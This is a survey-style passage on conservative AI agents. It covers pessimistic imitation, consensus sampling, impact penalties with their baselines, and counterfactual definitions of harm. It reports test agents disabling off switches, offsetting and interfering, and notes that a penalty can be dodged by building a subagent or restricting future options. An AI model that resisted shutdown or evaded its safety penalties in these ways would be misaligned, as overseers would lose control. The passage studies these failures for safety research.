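An agent that stays close to the pessimistic imitator must also sometimes decline to act. In the extreme case, the plausible models agree on nothing, so every action has probability zero. Someone then has to be available to take over, which is hard to arrange for an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

The third drawback is limited performance. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One commenter suggested that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably also extrapolate normal behaviour there. Another answered that rewards can be extrapolated further than behaviour can. A person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if finding it involves steps that no person would have taken.

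Cohen and colleagues accept that the method limits superhuman ability, and aim for an agent that is decently superhuman and avoids catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter argued informally in an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), that a related agent could modestly outperform its human mentor by using patterns it was sufficiently confident about. The objection is strongest for tasks like the malaria cure, where the unusual steps are the reason for using the AI.

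### Versions that can run

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) turn a similar idea into a method that works with existing models. The user has k models and believes at least s are safe, but doesn't know which. The method draws an output from a model picked at random. It accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The risk of a bad output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

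One test of consensus sampling used three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures for 30 prompts. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts when R was 1, and answered all of them when R was 4. The method would usually decline to produce long texts, because even two harmless language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer. It also replaces trust in a person with trust in several models, and can't remove a fault they share.

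*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also uses a person as the baseline, but avoids Bayesian inference by assuming that what an agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones. The agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking fall towards zero. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features needed to describe a situation grows. It also requires a reliable measure of similarity between situations, which may be unavailable in the unprecedented situations that matter most.

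Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, train an imitator that continues only while a small set of other policies consistent with the expert's record agree with it. For example, a car trained on dry roads would pull over in a blizzard. Their guarantee weakens gradually when no available policy matches the expert exactly, a case that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda left open. But the method chooses the set of policies using recordings of the situations the expert met in the new environment, so the car example would require recordings from an earlier drive through a blizzard.

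*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to the Bayesian setting with an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when optimizing looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimizing will not cause any given simple event before a mentor has caused it. This rules out simple disasters that no mentor would cause, but the agent is still theoretical, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

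## Impact measures: the world in which the agent does nothing

Impact measures compare the world as it is with the world as it was before the agent started, or as it would be if the agent did nothing, so they don't require a trusted person for the agent to imitate. They are meant to prevent *side effects*, the damage an agent does because its goal leaves something out. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot takes that path and breaks it.

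Instead of listing everything in the room that the robot must not damage, designers can use a single penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s, b)

where r is the task reward, s the current state of the world, b the baseline state and d a measure of the deviation between them. The coefficient β is a price, as in KL-regularized fine-tuning, so the agent may make any change that the task reward pays for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why this flexibility is useful. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. The few seconds that the robot saves by walking through the vase should not.

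The case for penalizing change in general depends on the premise that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, and that a random change is therefore more likely to be very bad than very good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) states this premise explicitly.

### The AI that was never switched on

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed using the world in which the AI was never switched on as the reference. They wanted a powerful AI built to make paperclips to make a few more and otherwise leave the world alone. To make the comparison precise, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then maximizes its goal minus μ · R, where R measures how much the future differs depending on whether the signal arrives.

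Every action rearranges atoms, so an exact comparison would always show a difference. Armstrong and Levinstein would instead describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of these variables' values.

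That version can miss large changes, because with so many variables every single combination is extremely unlikely. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and the AI moves the world into a different million, also equally likely. The world has changed completely, but no combination's probability has changed by more than one in a million. Total variation distance, which also compares the probabilities of sets of combinations, would be 1.

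Choosing μ is also risky. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. There may be no useful range, since the mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or later AI research.

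### Three baselines

Most later work uses simulated agents that have a "no-op", an action that does nothing. It compares three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Initial inaction* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until its last step and then done nothing.

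*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction and explained what each baseline assumes. Using the starting state as the baseline assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit them. Initial inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange it to suit them, and stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

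Stepwise inaction alone misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it lands, doing nothing at the last step would not have saved it, so the penalty never applies. Designers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the actual state, so the penalty applies when the agent drops it.

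### Measuring the change

The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It takes its maximum value after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to fix this. Let R(x; y) be γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If y is out of reach, R is zero. The measure averages the loss of reachability over all states y:

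d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Suppose a robot can be at A or B, and a vase is intact or broken. The robot can move between A and B in one step, carefully or carelessly, and a careless move breaks the vase. It starts at A with the vase intact, and γ is 0.9.

| State to reach | From the baseline (robot stays at A) | After a careful move to B | After a careless move to B |
|---|---|---|---|
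| At A, vase intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| At B, vase intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| At A, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At B, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

The careless move loses 1 and 0.9 on the first two states, which gives 1.9/4, or 0.475. If the careless move earns a reward of 1 and the careful one 0.9, the robot moves carefully for any β between about 0.23 and 19. With a lower β it breaks the vase, and with a higher one it stays at A.

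Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility*, which replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. It takes the highest reward the agent could still achieve for each goal and averages how much these values change, counting both increases and decreases. If there are four goals, each to reach a different one of the four states, the penalties are 0.095 for the careful move and 0.5225 for the careless one.

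Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for increases as well as decreases in its ability to achieve goals, because an agent facing shutdown can increase its ability to achieve almost any goal by avoiding shutdown. A penalty that counted only decreases would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting increases can also discourage beneficial changes.

### How each baseline fails

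Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with using the starting state for comparison in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. After that, the agent can no longer reach states that include the dish. The agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, although its task has nothing to do with sushi, and the researchers call this behaviour *interference*.

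Initial inaction removes the incentive to interfere, since the diner also eats the dish in the world where the agent does nothing. But it creates another incentive. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a deviation for which the agent is penalized at every later step. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

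With stepwise inaction, the penalty for saving the vase applies only once, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But it also gains nothing by undoing harm it has set in motion. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives the example of a car whose task is to reach the end of a straight road:

1. The car is standing still and accelerates. The rollout predicts that it will keep its speed, run a red light and hit a pedestrian, so the penalty for the collision applies immediately.
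2. The car is now moving, and doing nothing means driving on. The collision happens in the baseline too, so driving on costs nothing more.
3. Stopping would save the pedestrian, but it doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. It would probably add one, because it departs from the default.

No value of β makes the car set off and then stop at the light. If β is high, the car never sets off, and if it is low, the car drives through the light. An initial-inaction baseline would favour stopping, because in that baseline the car stays parked and the pedestrian lives.

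Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but an agent whose task is to save a vase should not break it afterward. Stepwise inaction discourages undoing the effect in both cases, while initial inaction encourages it in both.

### Results in small environments

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each measure in small grid worlds, averaging over 20 runs. Besides the sushi and vase tests, they used a test in which the quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch. They did not run the off-switch test with stepwise inaction. The table lists the tests that each combination failed.

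| Measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Box, vase | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted, decreases only | Sushi | Vase, off switch | None |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decreases only | Sushi | Off switch | None |
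| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Sushi | Vase (in some runs), off switch | None |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |

Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state only because the agent could never return to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's behavior. Stepwise inaction passed every test with the other two measures, but this is less impressive than it looks because none of the tests resembles the red light. The team also used the true performance to pick β in each test, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their penalties.

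Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. Their agent used attainable utility with stepwise inaction, rollouts and 30 randomly generated goals, and passed all five. They then changed one feature at a time. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interfered with a moving pallet and disabled its off switch. With initial inaction as the baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only decreases, it disabled the switch.

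A version without rollouts also disabled the switch. With the discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 units to an agent whose auxiliary goal is to stay on. Waiting one step before disabling the switch is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with being shut down.

The two teams disagree on one point, since every agent that Krakovna and colleagues tested with the starting-state baseline left the off switch alone. That result seems to depend on how one implements the penalty.

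The random goals worked surprisingly well, although none described the side effects in the tests, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues conclude that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting some of them often protects the ability the designers care about.

### Results in larger environments

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The game takes place on a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where small disturbances can spread chaotically. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Green cells don't affect the reward, but disturbing them counts as a side effect.

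Here the team used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent explore at random, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
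| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% of the unpenalized agent's | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

They also trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. It did well on side effects in the three tasks where little changed by itself. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, because the environment kept drifting from the starting state whatever the agent did.

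These results show that the method isn't limited to toy grids, but the agents faced the same environments in testing as in training. In a separate set of runs, stronger penalties eventually made the agent stop moving.

The side-effect score measures how far the final green cells are from where they would have been without the agent, so its baseline is initial inaction. The team therefore trained the agent against one baseline and evaluated it against another. This causes no trouble in SafeLife, where the designers want the agent to leave the green cells alone. In the red-light example, however, stopping would score well against one baseline and badly against the other.

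### What doing nothing assumes

A car on a winding road crashes if its controller does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would face no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash in the do-nothing baseline spills the coffee too. The same applies to anything else the crash would destroy.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the baseline should represent a safe policy, and that doing nothing often isn't safe in tasks that need continuous control. Initial inaction has the same problem if an AI takes over from a human driver at speed, because it leaves the car with no driver. Armstrong and Levinstein's original reference does better here, because the human would still be driving if nobody had switched the AI on, but it is harder to simulate than the no-op.

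Designers could replace the no-op with a policy that follows the road, but Krakovna and colleagues consider it hard to define such a policy without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts write a safe policy, but say this takes time and isn't always possible.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is unsafe. Bad things that happen by default aren't side effects of the agent, because the agent doesn't cause them. The baseline is meant to exclude them from the penalty, so that the agent has no reason to interfere.

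In a comment on Krakovna's post, adamShimi challenged this view, arguing that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what should not. On this argument, an agent should depart from a bad baseline and be penalized only for departing from a good one. Krakovna replied that saying what should happen usually takes human input specific to each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. If nobody deploys an AI and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the AI's impact.

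That reply works for initial inaction but not for stepwise inaction, where the default includes the results of the agent's own earlier actions. The pedestrian's death is the default only because the car accelerated, so comparing against that baseline fails to count a harm that the agent caused.

Even when the baseline is initial inaction, an outcome can be low-impact and still unacceptable. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser correctly, because saving the Earth would be an enormous change from the baseline. They propose using two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which assumes that the other is off. Alice computes one coordinate for the laser and Bob computes the other. If Bob were off, the laser would miss whatever Alice did, so her correct answer counts as low impact, and the same holds for Bob.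 Because both are actually on, the laser deflects the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can detect that the other is on. It also requires people to know in advance that they want this particular change.

In the same discussion, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, suggested replacing the no-op with a simple policy trained to represent what should normally happen. This would give the car a sensible default, but the designers would again have to show that the learned reference is trustworthy.

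### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. Their agent therefore earns an extra reward for remaining able to complete a future task. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and the method draws one at random.

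By itself, this reward brings back interference. The agent takes the diner's food so that it can still do future tasks involving food. To prevent this, the method imagines a second agent that has done nothing since the start and now pursues the same future task. If the real agent needs n steps to finish the task and the imaginary one needs m, the extra reward is

γ^max(n, m)

If the diner has eaten the food in the imaginary agent's world, m is infinite and the reward for that task is zero, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food. It also gains nothing by becoming faster than the imaginary agent. In a world without randomness, the incentives are the same as with relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in such a world, an agent with no other task can do no better than follow the baseline policy. This is their definition of having no incentive to interfere.

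In the sushi test, an exact version of the method interfered in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. It also avoided side effects in the three side-effect tests that were small enough to run it on. A neural-network approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. It caused between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects per episode, depending on the test, while an agent with no extra reward caused 1 to 3.

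Because the agent is compared with an imaginary agent that does nothing from the start, it closes the door and stops at the red light, but it can also put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna proposes giving the task reward at every step the vase is safe, not just for the act of saving it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task is done. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after completing its task has a reason to resist shutdown.

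In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. The agent would then close the door behind it but have no reason to reverse changes made long ago, which people may now rely on. The penalty would still not cover harmful effects that appear after the period ends.

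### Ways around the penalty

An agent can also reduce its penalty by changing what it would be able to do. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a comment on Vika's post that the stepwise penalty is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that an agent may accept a loss to restrict its own future choices.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which is worth 0.9^n to a robot n steps away. The robot's task takes it along a corridor that starts seven steps from the button, passes within three steps of it and ends seven steps away. Its ability to press the button rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls again, for a total penalty of 0.50. If the robot first prevents itself from turning towards the button for 18 steps, the earliest it could press the button is after 21 steps, so its ability drops to 0.11, for a penalty of 0.37. Walking along the corridor then adds no penalty, because the robot's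 position no longer affects how soon it could press the button. The restriction lowers the total penalty by 0.13, even though the robot was never going to turn towards the button.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to measures that depend on the best the agent could do, such as attainable utility, rather than to resetting the baseline at every step. A measure that compares only features of the world mostly avoids the problem, although an agent might still put itself in a state where some actions don't work.

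An agent might also build a second machine, or subagent, to act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that this defeats every impact measure that uses stepwise inaction, because once the subagent is running, it would do the same things even if the agent did nothing at the latest step. With initial inaction, the baseline has no subagent, so a measure based on features of the world would count what the subagent does, but a measure of the agent's own abilities might not. Naiff and Goel explain that a measure of the agent's own abilities can stop it from losing abilities, but an agent that isn't allowed to gain power can let its subagent gain it instead.

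### Which changes matter

Even with a perfect baseline, there is still the problem of deciding which differences count. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

Lindner and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that can foresee this faces a large penalty for everything it does, so it does nothing. If designers lower β until it acts, the penalty may no longer prevent a hurricane, because the measure doesn't distinguish a hurricane from a different pattern of clouds. They conclude that deviation measures need some notion of which changes are good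 or bad. That would restore part of the list of harms that impact measures were meant to replace.

### Language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility to agents built from language models. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a baseline action a₀:

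Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The baseline action might be to do nothing or to defer to a person. The agent chooses the action that maximizes its own score minus λ · Δ. After each step, λ rises if the action caused a loss above a target rate α and falls otherwise, so designers don't have to guess its value in advance.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations. After T steps, it can exceed α by at most

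( (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T

where λ₀ is the starting value, η the size of the adjustments and λ* a value high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. With their η of 0.1 and λ₀ of zero, and supposing λ* is 1, the excess after 100 steps could be 11 percentage points. They add that a method that controls an average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. This makes the baseline normative, unlike the one Krakovna defended. In a coding experiment, the baseline was a minimal patch that the experimenters had kept free of planted flaws. The other main test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and stealing. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action that a language model judged to have the fewest violations. The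 table shows the results for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The first row has a zero because loss is defined to count only violations beyond the fewest available at that moment. If every option involves stealing something, an agent that steals as little as possible has zero loss. This is fair if the agent got into that situation by chance, but its loss is also zero if its own earlier choices led there, as with the car at the red light.

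## Harm: what would otherwise have happened to the person

An impact measure counts changes to the world whether or not they leave anyone worse off, while philosophers who study harm look at how a particular person fares. Under the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. The reference is the life the person would otherwise have had, and the measure is the difference in well-being between that life and the actual one. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition of harm. The definition explains why a surgeon who causes pain while removing an inflamed appendix doesn't harm the patient overall.

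### Preemption and withheld benefits

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley raised two objections to the account that he considered very serious. One is preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) retells Bradley's example, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. It also implies that a thief who robs Bob just before another thief would have done so does not harm him. The excuse that someone else would have done it has the same form, and it also appears in AI companies' policies.

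The other objection is that the account counts withheld benefits as harms. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a jumble and that philosophers should replace it. Justin Klocksiem defended the account in the same year. In one case from the debate, Betty is drowning, and Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of the water. Betty is better off than if she had drowned. But Klocksiem observes that it seems possible to rescue someone without breaking her arm, and Betty is worse off than she would have been after such a rescue. The account can therefore imply either that Veronica harmed Betty or that she didn't, depending on what "otherwise"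 means.

### The expected and the required course of events

Robert Nozick dealt with a similar ambiguity in *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, a proposal is a threat if it would make the consequences of someone's choice worse than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better. But "expected" can mean predicted or morally required. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all. Nozick suggested that when the two courses of events differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes this proposal a threat.

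The baseline can be descriptive (what was predicted to happen) or normative (what was required to happen). Richens and colleagues use a normative baseline in a variant of the golf clubs case, where Bob has paid for the clubs in advance and the shop clerk doesn't hand them over. The clerk has harmed Bob because she owed him the clubs. With a purely descriptive baseline, a clerk who cheated every customer would not count as harming any of them, because the baseline would already include the cheating.

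They treat medical neglect in the same way. If a patient dies untreated, a doctor who had a duty to treat the patient may have caused harm, while a passing stranger with no such duty only failed to help. Neither treated the patient, and the judgments differ only because each person's inaction is compared with a different reference.

### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues made the account precise by comparing what an agent did with a *default action*, which the user of the definition chooses. Suppose the agent took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. Let ā be the default action, U the person's utility, and y* an outcome the default might have produced. The harm is

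h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }

For each outcome y* that the default could have led to, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would not have been. It averages these amounts, weighting each by the probability that the default would have led to y* for this person, given what actually happened. Calculating that probability requires a causal model that includes hidden traits, such as allergies.

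Their main example is a disease that half of patients survive without treatment. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. The table assumes that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have survived untreated.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
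|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is zero for A and 0.1 for B. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so an agent that maximizes survival is indifferent between the two treatments. An agent that maximizes U − λh prefers A for any λ above zero.

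Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalizes variance never makes the clever trade, because the penalty includes market fluctuations that the assistant didn't cause. If the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment. If the default is to leave the investment alone, an assistant that penalizes harm makes the clever trade when λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is smaller.

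Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any reward based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which maximizing the reward can select a needlessly harmful action. This holds even if the agent trains again in the new conditions. For example, developers could try to avoid counterfactuals by giving a lower reward for deaths after treatment B than for deaths after A. This works while B is the treatment that kills people and A is harmless. If the two treatments swap roles and the survival rates stay equal, the same rewards favour the harmful treatment.

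### What a trial can't show

A randomized trial gives some patients the treatment and others nothing, but it never shows how the same patient would have fared with and without it. Trials of treatments A and B would both show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it, so they couldn't reveal that B kills people who would have lived.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that trial data determine the fraction of people harmed only in degenerate cases. Within nearly every group of patients who share the same recorded characteristics, one of the two options would have to give everyone the same outcome. Otherwise the data only set limits. If p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, then

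max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The upper limit holds because everyone harmed would survive untreated and die when treated, so the fraction harmed can't exceed the fraction of patients in either group. If 50% survive untreated and 80% survive treated, the fraction harmed is between 0 and 20%. The 10% figure for treatment B is based on the assumption that the allergy is equally common in robust and frail patients.

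Recording more about each patient can narrow these limits, but adding patients to the trial doesn't. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. Without treatment, 90% of one group and 10% of the other survive. With treatment, 80% of each group survive. Applying the limits to each group and averaging gives a range of 5% to 15% of patients harmed. The trial now proves that the treatment harms some people, although the overall survival rates haven't changed.

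The same difficulty arises in an application to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to trial data, with no drug as the default, and calculated that a slightly lower dose than the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The model assumes that the random factors affecting a patient's symptoms would be the same at every dose, which the trials can't confirm.

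### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their definition of causation can keep some facts as they actually were when we imagine the alternative. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we keep that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. In the golf clubs case, Robin's default is to have no clubs, so he suffers no harm. A waiter who gets no tip suffers harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

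Richens and colleagues can also handle preemption, as when a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2. They do this by ignoring the first robbery's effect on the second thief, but the user has to decide when to ignore such effects. They compare the robbery with a case in which someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The causal structure is the same, yet people tend to see harm only in the robbery. Richens and colleagues conclude that the two judgements answer different questions about harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing which effects to ignore, and that this choice needs a more principled method.

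A default utility also works better than a default action when a standard treatment goes wrong. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the treatment with itself, so the measured harm is zero. A reasonable default utility would register the harm, because the patient ends up below it. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action here should be no treatment, since a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do. That gives the expected verdict, but the user has to know which question to ask before choosing the baseline.

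Other cases favour a default action. In one, an officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so under the comparative account, the officer did no harm. But if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition with a default utility implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

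That definition can also erase the difference between treatments A and B. If survival is the default and all three options count as alternatives, a death counts as harm whenever another option would have saved the patient. If the traits that determine each patient's response are independent, this happens to 16% of patients under each treatment. Counting only no treatment as an alternative restores the figures of 0% and 10%, but that amounts to choosing a default action.

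Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such choices. In their example, a self-driving car avoids a worse collision with a stationary car by swerving into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If alerting him counts as an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition identifies what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

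### When the baseline keeps changing

Comparing treatments by how many people they harm can produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three options for latent tuberculosis, which has not yet become active disease. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak ones, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

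| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1/6) | Latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Resists strong antibiotics (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Resists weak antibiotics (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. These limits hold regardless of how each patient's outcomes under the three options are related.

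A hospital might adopt any new treatment that helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with current practice. It would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than they would have been with no treatment. Fine-tuning methods that repeatedly replace the reference model carry a similar risk.

The circle arises because counting people gives a small loss the same weight as a large one. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility instead, which can't produce a circle and which a trial can estimate. The ranking then depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes have utilities of 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, and other utilities that keep the outcomes in the same order can produce any ranking. Average utility also can't distinguish treatment A from treatment B. Keeping one baseline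 for every comparison also avoids the circle, since each option then has a single harm rate.

### Training a policy to avoid harm

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train policies on records of past decisions and penalize harm to individuals. For people in state x, the harm rate of action a relative to a reference action a′ is

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

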